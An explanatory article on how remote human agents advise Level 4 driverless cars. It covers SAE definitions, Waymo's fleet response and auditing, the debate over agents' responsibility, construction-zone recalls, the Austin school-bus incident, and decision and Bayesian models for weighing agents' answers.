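# Remote human control and guidance of self-driving cars

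## Why driverless cars still have people on call

Software steers, brakes and accelerates a driverless car on public roads, with nobody at the wheel. Companies run driverless taxis and shuttles, as well as driverless trucks on American freeways. They also employ people at screens in an operations centre, sometimes on another continent, to help a car when its software cannot handle a situation. MITRE (2025), an American non-profit research organisation whose staff visited leading centres, lists this help first among seven critical elements of a centre. The instruction channel is the two-way link that carries camera views and questions from the car to a person, and instructions back to the car.

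### What Level 4 promises

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from the standards body SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually cite by its number, J3016. Its definitions start from the dynamic driving task, which is what a driver does from moment to moment: steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road, reacting to what is on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Choosing where to go and when to leave is not part of this task. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can carry out the whole task on a sustained basis.

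Six levels, from 0 to 5, describe how driving is divided between software and people. At Level 0 a person does all of it. At Levels 1 and 2 the software steers, controls the speed, or both, while a human driver watches the road and does the rest. At Level 3 the automated driving system (ADS) drives by itself, but someone must be ready to take over when it issues a request. At Level 4 the ADS does all the driving and, if a part fails or conditions become unsuitable, brings the car to a safe stop without relying on anyone to step in. It can do this only within its operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its makers built it. A Level 5 system would have no such limits.

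That safe stop is called the minimal risk condition, which SAE International describes as "a stable, stopped condition" for a trip that cannot or should not go on. Depending on what has failed and where, the car may pull onto the shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, or simply halt in its lane. Interiano (2026), writing to the US senator Edward Markey for a company that runs driverless trucks, says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a truck that requests help and gets no answer would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The minimal risk condition does not cover failures that disable the ADS itself, such as the loss of both main and backup power. For those, the vehicle may have a cruder mechanism that stops it wherever it is.

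A system's level describes what its manufacturer intends. The manufacturer assigns the level because, according to SAE International, no complete set of tests could establish it. An automated driving system that sometimes relies on a remote person to take over when it cannot continue is Level 3, not Level 4. A Level 4 car may therefore need people to finish its trip, but it must be able to stop safely without them. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" partly because it hides this kind of dependence, and prefers "cooperative" for a system that relies on communication with outsiders.

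A Level 4 car with nobody to ask is supposed to stop, which can cause trouble on a real street. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of driverless cars that stopped in bad places. In 2023, about ten robotaxis halted together in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets. During a storm in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as a precaution and partly obstructed traffic, including at a ramp. The reasoning behind the minimal risk condition is that a stationary car is less likely to hit anything. This is right as far as it goes, but it depends on everyone else being able to get round the car, and an ambulance crew sometimes cannot. The reports come from news stories, hearings and court papers, so the paper gives no rate for such incidents, but it does show why somebody has to be able to get a stopped car moving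 again.

### One request, step by step

Motional, a robotaxi company with agents in Las Vegas, described how this works in a March 2026 letter to Markey. For example, when a car arrives at a pick-up area where someone has set out unusual traffic controls, the ADS detects that the scene is unusual, stops the car safely and sends the centre a request with information about the situation and its own plan.

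The car's sensors produce far more data than a mobile network can easily carry, so onboard equipment has to compress the pictures, and software at the centre unpacks them for the agent's screens. Each stage of the exchange adds a short delay, called latency. Motional's agents can view the feeds from the outside cameras and sensors but can't see into the cabin.

The agent can approve the car's plan or suggest another one. In Motional's example, the agent suggests two lane changes that would take the car around congestion by an outer lane, so that it doesn't have to wait for the traffic to clear. The ADS checks its surroundings again at the moment it acts, and the car does not go if there is an object in the planned path, whatever the agent has suggested. If the connection drops partway through, the ADS moves the car to a safe position or keeps it in one. If nobody can solve the problem remotely,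 the car stays where it is and the company may send someone to it. Motional says most of these exchanges take place while the car is stopped or moving very slowly.

### From answering a question to driving

In the lightest form of help, a remote agent only answers a question about what the car should do. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over. The agent looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The agent may also approve a manoeuvre that the ADS has planned but not started. A more involved form of help is proposing a path. If the car meets unannounced roadworks, the agent gives it a new route around them, which the ADS then drives.

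All of this is remote assistance, which SAE International defines as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle so that the trip can continue when the ADS "encounters a situation it cannot manage". The person giving this help is called a remote agent, and the ADS still performs the whole driving task. In remote driving, by contrast, a person outside the car steers, brakes and accelerates in real time and has the authority to overrule the ADS. Services run by Tesla and Vay allow this. A remote driver might bring back a delivery vehicle that has broken down and parked itself at the roadside.

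For years, people in the trade have used the same words for different kinds of remote operation. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assisting from driving by where the human input enters the car's software. It divides the software into three stages: "sense", where it works out what is around the car; "plan", where it picks a manoeuvre, a path and a speed; and "act", where it controls the steering, throttle and brakes. The person is assisting if their input enters at "sense" or "plan", and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or the actuators.

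A steering wheel and pedals therefore don't prove that a remote agent is driving the car. Shi and colleagues imagine an agent with both who looks at a patch of shadow on the road and steers as if to drive over it. If the car's software treats the steering only as a sign that the shadow is harmless, the agent has given assistance. Some actions are hard to classify under any scheme, such as ordering a safe stop, releasing a waiting car, switching off the ADS or sounding the horn. An earlier proposal by Wolf and other colleagues puts these in a separate class called remote intervention.

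All of these people differ from a safety driver, the employee who sits behind the wheel while a company tests its system. A safety driver watches the road the whole time and can grab the wheel without waiting for a request or a network. A remote agent usually sees nothing until the car calls. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for some thirty years, told AutoVision News, in *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, that a car may fail to call when it should because it "is driving confused without realizing it". A safety driver might catch that, but an agent who waits for calls has no chance to. Companies like remote staff because many cars can share them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis.

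### Four jobs

In the most common description of the work, a remote agent interprets something the car can't. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, lists examples of what an agent may have to judge: an odd-looking traffic light or sign, the hand signals of someone directing traffic, whose turn it is at a one-lane bridge, and whether a shape on the road is a person or a trick of the light.

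In other cases the car may interpret the scene correctly but lack permission to proceed. For example, if a lorry blocks the lane, the only way past may be over the centre line, into the lane for oncoming traffic. A human driver would look, wait and go, but software that follows the rules strictly needs somebody to allow the exception. May Mobility's letter to Markey describes much the same job for its agents, who suggest or approve choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior".

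Some cars get stuck even though there is no rule to bend and little to interpret. They need a way out of a blocked street or, failing that, a worker to come and fetch them. The need for this help can shrink as the software improves. Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by early 2026, and it credits better lane changing and avoidance. Motional does not give the total number of interactions, so these figures show that the mix of requests changed, but not whether the cars call less often.

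The last job is to speak to police and fire crews after something has gone wrong, and to decide whether a car that has been in a collision may move. At Waymo a separate team does this. The decision can have serious consequences. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian and stopped. It alerted its operations centre but began to pull over without waiting for a reply, dragging the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath. Koopman uses the case to show how much would have depended on an agent if the car had waited.

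### Convenience or safety

The companies' position follows from the definition of Level 4. Interiano writes that Aurora's system "is designed to operate safely without" remote agents and follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Waymo likewise says its ADS can use or reject advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, records the same assurance from all seven companies the senator questioned in 2026. On this view, remote assistance keeps the service running but isn't needed for safety, because a missing answer only delays the passenger and the system rejects a bad one.

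Koopman agrees that a car that recognises its limits and calls for help is working as it should, and that needing help does not make the technology a failure. But he rejects the idea that the person who responds has no part in safety. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, he argues this using the example of a vehicle that follows a fixed track along the road, so that the only decisions left are when to stop and when to go.

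Koopman argues that people whose advice will very probably alter what a car does, where somebody's safety depends on it, are in effect remote drivers and owe other road users care. He considers a series of cases, starting with someone on board who presses the accelerator at a red light and hits another road user. That person is plainly a driver, and at fault. The fault is the same if the person sits in a remote centre with a video feed and the same pedals. Next, two buttons, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals, and software handles the easy lights, connecting the person only when it cannot tell red from green. The button press then becomes one input among many to a machine-learning model, in a system whose training has made it almost certain that "go" moves the vehicle. Finally, the person's job title changes to "remote assistant". Pressing "go" at a red light still sends the vehicle into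 the junction, and Koopman can find no point in the series, other than the change of title, at which the responsibility could have gone away. In his view, J3016 cannot settle the matter because safety is outside its scope. Who would be legally liable for a mistake is a separate question, and the law varies from place to place.

The argument assumes that a car nearly always goes when an agent tells it to, which the companies deny. Motional describes a safeguard in which the ADS checks for hazards such as an object in the path, and an ADS can do that whatever the agent has said. It is harder to see how it could check an agent's answer to a question that it could not answer itself. A car that cannot tell whether a light is red has little basis for rejecting an agent's "green" unless it detects cross traffic. In a similar case in January 2024, Koopman recounts, a Waymo car ran a red light after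 a remote agent gave it a wrong command, and a moped rider who had a green light fell, apparently while reacting to the car. No injuries were reported. The case shows that an ADS can fail to catch an agent's mistake, but not how often this happens.

Shi and colleagues distinguish assistance from driving in their definitions, yet they give the critics some support. They write that as long as the car stays inside its operational design domain, the ADS avoids collisions and the agent need not watch. But an agent may tell the car that an area is drivable after the ADS has detected an object there, and the car may then disregard the object. In that situation, they don't expect the ADS to avoid a collision reliably, and they want a person to monitor the car continuously. SAE International's example of the harmless empty bag looks very much like such a case.

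Markey's office also objects that cars that stop when the link fails must depend on the link. This objection is weak on its own, because a Level 4 car is supposed to stop when it cannot continue, and Motional says its cars do so out of caution. The objection is stronger where there is no safe place to stop. Outsiders would learn more from a count of how often an ADS rejects a wrong instruction than from either side's reasoning, but all seven companies refused to disclose even how often their agents step in.

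## How Waymo's cars ask people for advice

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, operates in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Its cars get human advice through a remote assistance service that the company has also called fleet response. Waymo's 2024 blog post *Fleet response* compares the service to phoning a friend and shows what the remote helper can see and say. Waymo gave more recent accounts on 17 February 2026 in a public statement and a longer letter to Senator Markey.

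### What makes a car ask

Waymo's remote agents wait in a shared pool. When a car's automated driving system (ADS) sends a request, it goes to a free agent certified for that kind of question. The reply takes seconds on average. The agent then returns to the pool, and their next request may come from a different car.

A car asks for advice when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help. The 2024 post gives the example of a construction site where the cones stand in an odd pattern, making it unclear which lane they close. Waymo also explains in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but may ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. Some requests have nothing to do with driving, such as checking whether anyone is in the car or whether the cabin is clean. These checks presumably require a view of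 the inside, which Motional's agents don't have. Waymo treats the exact boundaries of its system as confidential, so outsiders know the triggers only from examples like these.

According to Waymo's letter, the ADS may ask for advice as an extra precaution even when it could confidently proceed. Meanwhile, it decides for itself whether to keep driving or wait, and it resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. For example, a car that asks about some cones from a distance may detect which lane they close once it gets nearer.

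### What the agent sees and can answer

The agent's screen shows live video from the outside cameras next to a three-dimensional model of what the car perceives around it. If the video shows a barrier that is missing from the model, the agent knows what the software has missed. The agent can also rewind the video to see, for example, whether a van stopped in the lane pulled up ten seconds ago or has been there since the car arrived. The right advice may differ between the two cases.

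In most exchanges, the car asks a question and a human agent answers it. The simplest answer is a yes or no, as at the dark traffic light. The agent can also influence the car's path indirectly by telling it which lane the cones close, because the ADS then plans around the closure. The agent can also ask the car to use a particular lane. In the most complex scenes, the agent proposes a path for the car to consider.

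Waymo illustrates this last kind of answer with an example in which one of its cars and a truck blocked each other on a narrow street. Waymo's cars don't normally drive over private driveways, but the agent guided this one to make more room than it would have made by itself, so that the truck could get through. The car could presumably see the driveway well enough but lacked permission to use it.

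### What the car can refuse

The ADS can follow a suggestion, delay it or reject it. In a video cited in Waymo's letter, an agent suggests a route, but the car waits because it has detected a cyclist who will soon be in the way. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room, the agent suggests rejoining the road, and the car does so. Waymo says it checks every software release to make sure the ADS still rejects unsafe paths.

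This safeguard is weaker when the agent answers a question that the ADS could not resolve itself, such as whether a light is red. In the example with the cones, an agent who wrongly says that the left lane is closed only delays the car a little, but if the agent wrongly says that it is open, the car may drive into it. The ADS will then reject the answer only if its sensors detect something in the way, and a closed lane can be empty for hundreds of metres before the first worker. In Austin, a car accepted an agent's wrong answer about a school bus.

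If the ADS stops the car despite the advice, the car may later start driving again by itself, so it doesn't always need a roadside worker.

### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

On 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The cars drove over four million miles a week and provided over 400,000 rides. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. The fleet has since grown. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts it at 4,488 cars in November, so the ratio may have changed.

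The ratio doesn't measure how independent the cars are, because it doesn't show how often they ask for advice. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, during which the fleet drives four million miles, or about 340 miles for each hour that an agent works. If each agent answered one request a minute, the cars would get an answer about every six miles. At one request an hour, they would get one every 340 miles. The published numbers are equally consistent with both rates, and they leave out the requests that the ADS settles before anyone replies, which Waymo says are the vast majority. A company also has to employ enough people for its busiest hour, so some of the 70 will have little to do for much of the day.

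Waymo keeps these figures by city and time of day and uses them to plan staffing. It says that requests per mile have fallen materially over time, but it withholds the numbers as trade secrets and argues that a raw count would be a poor measure of how well the ADS performs. This argument has some merit, because a count that mixes cabin checks with proposed paths would be hard to interpret. But it doesn't apply to a count of the answers that changed where a car went, which Markey also requested and didn't receive.

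Each agent must pass a test for every type of request before handling it live, and must recertify every six months. Agents in the Philippines need a local driving licence and English at level B2, roughly upper intermediate, and they learn the road rules of the places where the cars drive. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and has to retrain. Waymo measures how accurately and how quickly agents answer. These two measures can conflict, because an agent who rewinds the video for a second look may answer more accurately but more slowly.

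### The Event Response Team and the 2 mph tool

Some tasks go only to Waymo's Event Response Team, its most senior agents, all of whom work in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to police and passengers, arrange towing and collect the records that regulators require. When a car detects a collision, it alerts the operators and is designed to pull over whether or not anyone confirms the collision. This is usually sensible, because a car that blocks traffic after a crash is a hazard, but it is safe only if the car can detect when someone is underneath it. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco was also pulling over without waiting for a reply.

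The team also has a tool for a car that has stopped on a high-speed road in the lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. At that speed, moving 20 metres would take about 22 seconds. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

In the same letter, Waymo says that nobody can start driving its cars remotely, but this tool comes closer to driving than anything else the company describes. By Shi and colleagues' test, the tool is assistance if the ADS still plans the movement, and driving if the chosen angle goes straight to the steering. Waymo's description is consistent with both. The low speed and fixed angles limit the harm an agent could do, and they make a short delay on the link matter less than it would if the agent had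 to keep correcting the steering. The alternative is to leave the car stopped beside fast traffic until a worker arrives.

### What the auditors examined

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance programme. The auditors reviewed how Waymo trains its agents and applies its policies, and spent several days watching the work at a remote assistance site. They also considered cybersecurity and whether the agents' activities met the definition of remote assistance or amounted to remote driving.

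TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices follow a 2023 best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group run by an affiliate of SAE International. Interiano writes that Aurora "led the charge" within the consortium to define remote assistance as distinct from remote control. The audit therefore compared Waymo with a standard from its own industry. The standard may still be sound, and a visit by outsiders is a better check than a company's word that its staff follow the manual.

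Even so, an audit of this kind examines procedures. It can establish that agents train for each type of request, but Waymo's account of the results doesn't include how often trained agents are wrong or how often the ADS catches their mistakes. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. Answering that would require tracking many requests from the car's question to what the car did next. The announcement also covers a second audit, in which TÜV SÜD again examined procedures, this time for managing Waymo's safety case (the formal argument, with evidence, that its cars are safe enough to deploy).

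### When asking is worth the wait

A car that asked about everything would hardly move, and a car that never asked would sometimes do something stupid. In principle, it should ask when the expected harm avoided is greater than the cost of waiting. Let p be the chance of an error if the car decides alone, q the chance of an error if it gets help, L the cost of an error and D the cost of the delay. The car should ask when

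(p − q) × L > D.

In an example with invented numbers, a car has a 0.5 per cent chance of making an error alone and a 0.1 per cent chance with help. Asking reduces the risk by 0.4 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the delay costs less than 0.4 per cent of what the error would cost. If the error would do $10,000 of damage, the limit is $40. Half a minute of a passenger's time is worth far less than that, so the car should ask. If the error would only send the car down a blocked street, at a cost of $50, the limit is 20 cents, and the car should probably proceed without asking.

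The expected cost of waiting depends heavily on where the car is. Suppose that stopping in the fast lane of a freeway carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a $100,000 crash. The stop then has an expected cost of $100, so the question worth asking in a car park is not worth asking there if the car has to stop to ask it. Asking also causes more delay when many cars need help at once, as happened during a blackout in San Francisco, because each request lengthens the queue for the others.

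A car can avoid much of this delay by asking early. At 25 mph, a car that detects strange cones 100 metres ahead has about nine seconds before it reaches them, which may be enough time to get an answer without stopping. This helps explain why Waymo's cars send so many questions that they end up resolving themselves. If an unneeded question takes only a few seconds of an agent's attention, the car can send one even when it is only slightly uncertain.

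Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl before they request help, so nearly every request delays them, but a late answer does no harm. Motional judges its agents partly by how long they take to connect and resolve a request. It can also use the paths they have reviewed as training data, so that the cars need help less often.

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, works more like Waymo. Its agents suggest a path or assess a scene, and the ADS decides what to do with the advice. Their screens also show what the car intends to do next, and they can hear what its microphones pick up, which would help when an emergency vehicle's siren is audible but the vehicle is still out of sight. To manage the queue, Zoox monitors how busy its agents are and, if necessary, brings in more, moves sessions to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. All its agents are in the United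 States.

The chance of an error with help, q, is never zero because agents make mistakes too, and it varies with the question. A person at a screen is probably better than software at guessing why a police officer is waving, but worse at judging whether a gap is 20 centimetres too narrow. When the person is no better than the car, p − q is zero or negative, and asking isn't worth even a short wait.

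### Cars that are confidently wrong

The rule has a serious weakness. It relies on the car's own estimate of p, so a car that is confidently wrong doesn't ask for help. Suppose that, in a scene unlike any in its training, the car's real chance of an error is 50 per cent, but the ADS puts it at 0.01 per cent. With q at 0.1 per cent, the ADS calculates that a person would make things slightly worse, so the car doesn't ask, even though help would have removed almost all the risk.

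Machine-learning software is prone to this kind of error. A program that sorts objects into categories typically divides its confidence among the categories it knows, so when it meets something new, it may assign nearly all its confidence to one wrong category. Engineers therefore try to detect unfamiliar scenes separately. One common method runs several networks, each trained a little differently, and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Another measures how far a scene lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation. Both methods can fail, since networks that learned from the same pictures can miss the same things, and a dangerous scene may differ from a familiar one only in a small sign.

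False alarms are another difficulty. If, to use invented numbers again, one scene in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, a detector might flag 95 per cent of those scenes but also 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Out of a million scenes, it would flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 9,999 ordinary ones, so an agent would handle about 105 needless requests for each useful one. Engineers could make the detector less sensitive to reduce the needless requests, but it would then miss more unfamiliar scenes.

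Waymo's practice of asking for advice even when the ADS could confidently proceed partly addresses this problem, because confidence is less likely to stop the ADS from asking. But the ADS must still recognise that the scene is ambiguous. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, describes what can happen when it does not. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

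The report doesn't specify whether any of these cars asked for help. A car that fails to recognise a closure sign has no reason to ask about it, so the Phoenix cars appear to have made their errors without registering any uncertainty. The Bay Area cases are less clear. Waymo attributes them to a failure to recognise the construction zone, to the ADS giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or to both. If a car did detect the cones and drove between them to avoid another hazard, better detection alone would not have stopped it.

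An earlier recall shows that gap between detecting a problem and acting on it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo cars on faster roads could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable, slow down and still not stop. Detecting such a hazard is of little use unless the car then stops or at least asks a person for advice.

Waymo addressed both problems with an update for construction zones, which it had installed on all its driverless cars by 29 June. The new software recognises the zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better, which could help a car that misses the sign, and expanded what remote agents can do after a car has wrongly entered a zone.

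Rivers reports eight more cases of Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. A department spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that Waymo cars' repeated entries into active construction zones were an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other cities too, so its cars now drive on few of the roads the 2 mph tool was made for.

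## The Austin school bus, where the person gave the wrong answer

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked a remote agent whether the bus's signals were active. The agent gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus. The cars that missed the ramp closure signs in Phoenix, by contrast, had apparently not asked anyone. The known facts about the Austin case come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them.

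### Six vehicles on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street. Its red lights were flashing, and both its stop arms, hinged signs that swing out from the driver's side, were extended. The street has two through lanes in each direction, no divider and a speed limit of 35 mph. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus with these signals on to stop and stay stopped. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road.

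The Waymo car, which had nobody inside, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

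Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question. The NTSB gives the order of events without saying that one caused another. If Shepardson is right, the car may have interpreted the bus correctly at first, then become less certain because other drivers were breaking the law. The NTSB also hasn't explained the agent's mistake. The agent was working in Michigan, so unfamiliarity with American school buses is an unlikely reason.

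### A recall for a different mistake

Waymo cars had been passing stopped school buses since at least September 2025. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street to the right of a bus, crossed in front of it near students getting off, and turned left around it. NHTSA opened an investigation that October.

School buses in Austin carry cameras that record passing cars. The school district had documented 19 violations by 24 November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road (Michigan Public, 2025).

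NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The ADS is designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. In mid-September, Waymo widely deployed a software release that changed how the ADS predicts other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again because the ADS determined that it was in the bus's way. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December, Waymo formally recalled 3,067 cars, all of which already had the correction.

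The correction made the car prioritise staying still for a bus with active signals over keeping out of its way. This could not prevent the error of 12 January, when the car set off after a person told it that there were no active signals. In its letter of 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo what role remote assistance played around school buses and what criteria the ADS or an agent used to decide that a car could proceed. It also asked for video of any remote assistance during the incidents.

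The violations continued, reaching 24 in Austin by mid-January, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). The NTSB added another incident, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). In November NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 cars. A recall query examines whether a recall has worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo finished installing the correction.

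A recall query does not establish that the correction failed, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the later incidents followed an agent's answer and how many followed a decision by the car's software. The NTSB's final report may give this breakdown for Austin, but Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the report to take 12 to 24 months.

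Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that the cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week and do better than human drivers (quoted in Education Week, 2026). Koopman roughly estimates that they break school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as people do. A fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses the cars have encountered, which NHTSA has requested from Waymo. It also needs equally good records from every city, but Austin's buses have cameras, while the reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car pass.

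### Why the car did not refuse

Waymo's ADS can reject advice when it detects something in the way, but in Austin the lane ahead was apparently clear. The law requires drivers to stop because a child may run into that lane from beside the bus. In the recall report, Waymo points out that its cars can detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a school bus. This reduces the risk, but better sensors don't shorten the braking distance. At 20 mph, a car that brakes hard and instantly on a dry road travels nearly six metres before it stops, so it can't stop in time for a child who steps out three metres ahead.

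The kind of advice also mattered. The agent only answered a question about what was there, and didn't propose a path or tell the car to go. Shi and colleagues' scheme counts classifying an object for the car as help at the "sense" stage, after which the ADS uses the answer to make its own plan. Driving past a school bus with no active signals is legal and usually safe, so the ADS appears to have made a reasonable plan from false information. A check for obstacles in the planned path would have found nothing wrong.

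To catch the mistake, the ADS would have had to check the agent's answer against what its cameras were still showing. The NTSB hasn't published the car's confidence estimate that the signals were active, or how much weight the software gave to the agent's "No".

### Weighing an answer instead of obeying it

A car can combine an agent's answer with its own evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car calculates a 90 per cent probability that a bus's signals are active. The agent wrongly says "no" 2 per cent of the time when they are active, and rightly says "no" 98 per cent of the time when they are not.

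In 1,000 stops like this, the signals are active in 900, and the agent wrongly says "no" in 18 of those. The signals are inactive in the other 100, and the agent rightly says "no" in 98. The car therefore receives 116 answers of "no", of which 18, or about 16 per cent, are wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(active | "no") = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16.

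The answer has moved the car a long way, from 90 per cent to 16, but there is still roughly a one in six chance that children are getting on or off. Whether the car should go depends on what each mistake costs. Let P be the chance that the signals are active after the answer, L the cost of wrongly passing the bus and D the cost of waiting for no reason. The car should proceed only if

P × L < (1 − P) × D.

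With P at about 0.16, waiting is the better choice unless a needless wait costs almost a fifth as much as wrongly passing the bus. Even if the only cost of passing were the $300 ticket that Austin's school district issues, according to Bot Mutiny, a needless wait would have to cost more than about $55 to justify going. Keeping an empty car still for a minute costs far less than that, and a realistic L would also include the chance of hitting a child.

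The same answer can be good enough when the car is initially less certain that the signals are active. If the car is only 50 per cent sure, a "no" from this agent brings the chance down to 2 per cent. If the car starts at 90 per cent, a "no" would bring the chance below 1 per cent only if the agent missed active signals no more than about once in 900 times. The car can also put off the decision and keep watching the stop arms, ask again, or wait for the bus to leave.

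### When the same thing misleads both

The calculation assumes that the agent's mistakes are independent of the car's. In Austin they may well have had a common cause. Traffic moving past a school bus is normally a fair sign that the bus's signals are off, but this time it was misleading. The car could detect the passing vehicles, and the agent could presumably see at least some of them on the video.

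Suppose the passing traffic lowers the car's own estimate that the signals are active from 90 to 60 per cent. If the ADS still uses a 2 per cent rate for how often the agent misses active signals, a "no" lowers the estimate to 3 per cent, and the car may go. But if the same traffic causes agents to miss active signals 30 per cent of the time in scenes like this one, the real chance that the signals are active is about 31 per cent. The car has counted the passing traffic twice, once in its own estimate and once through the agent, who was looking at the same vehicles.

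A poor picture can have the same effect, because the agent sees the street through the car's cameras. The Waymo car was facing east about half an hour after sunrise. The NTSB mentions no glare, but low sun could have washed out the flashing lights in the image and misled both the software and the agent. A company therefore needs to measure how often its agents are wrong in difficult scenes, because their average error rate over all answers would be too optimistic. It could also show the agent a close-up of the stop arm and ask about that, since traffic doesn't affect it.

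### Joining a scene midway

A driver who has followed a bus for a minute has seen it slow down, put on its lights and open its door, while a remote agent may see only the last few seconds. Psychologists call a person's grasp of what is going on around them situation awareness, and usually divide it into noticing things, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. For the school bus, this means noticing the lights, understanding that children are boarding and predicting that one may cross the road. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* argues that an operator who drops into a scene is likely to start with poorer awareness than a driver in the car, because video lacks much of what a driver would see, hear and feel. But the operator may have advantages, such as data from the car's sensors and from other cars in the fleet.

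*Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) studied what people notice in such videos. Ten participants watched eight clips from four types of road. When each clip stopped, they described aloud what was happening and what could happen next. The researchers chose free descriptions because a fixed question, which is what remote agents usually get, can direct attention to whatever it mentions.

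Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, measured how long the work takes. They analysed results from 34 people with the technical qualifications that German law requires for the job. Each participant dealt with three simulated problems. In the one closest to the Austin case, a shuttle had stopped because it couldn't interpret a puddle that reflected the surrounding buildings, and the participant had to look through its cameras and clear the shuttle to continue. In the other two, participants set a path around a parked vehicle and chose a new route around a closed road.

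Participants solved each problem three times: once with no other task, once while comparing each digit they heard with the previous one, and once while comparing each digit with the one two before it. They heard a new digit every five seconds. The digit tasks stood in for other demands on an agent's attention, such as a help request from a second car.

| Task | Average time to accept the request | Average time from acceptance to solution |
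|---|---|---|
| Clear the shuttle to cross the puddle | 6–7 seconds | 29–34 seconds |
| Set a path around the parked vehicle | 6–8 seconds | 47–54 seconds |
| Choose a new route | 6 seconds | 45–54 seconds |

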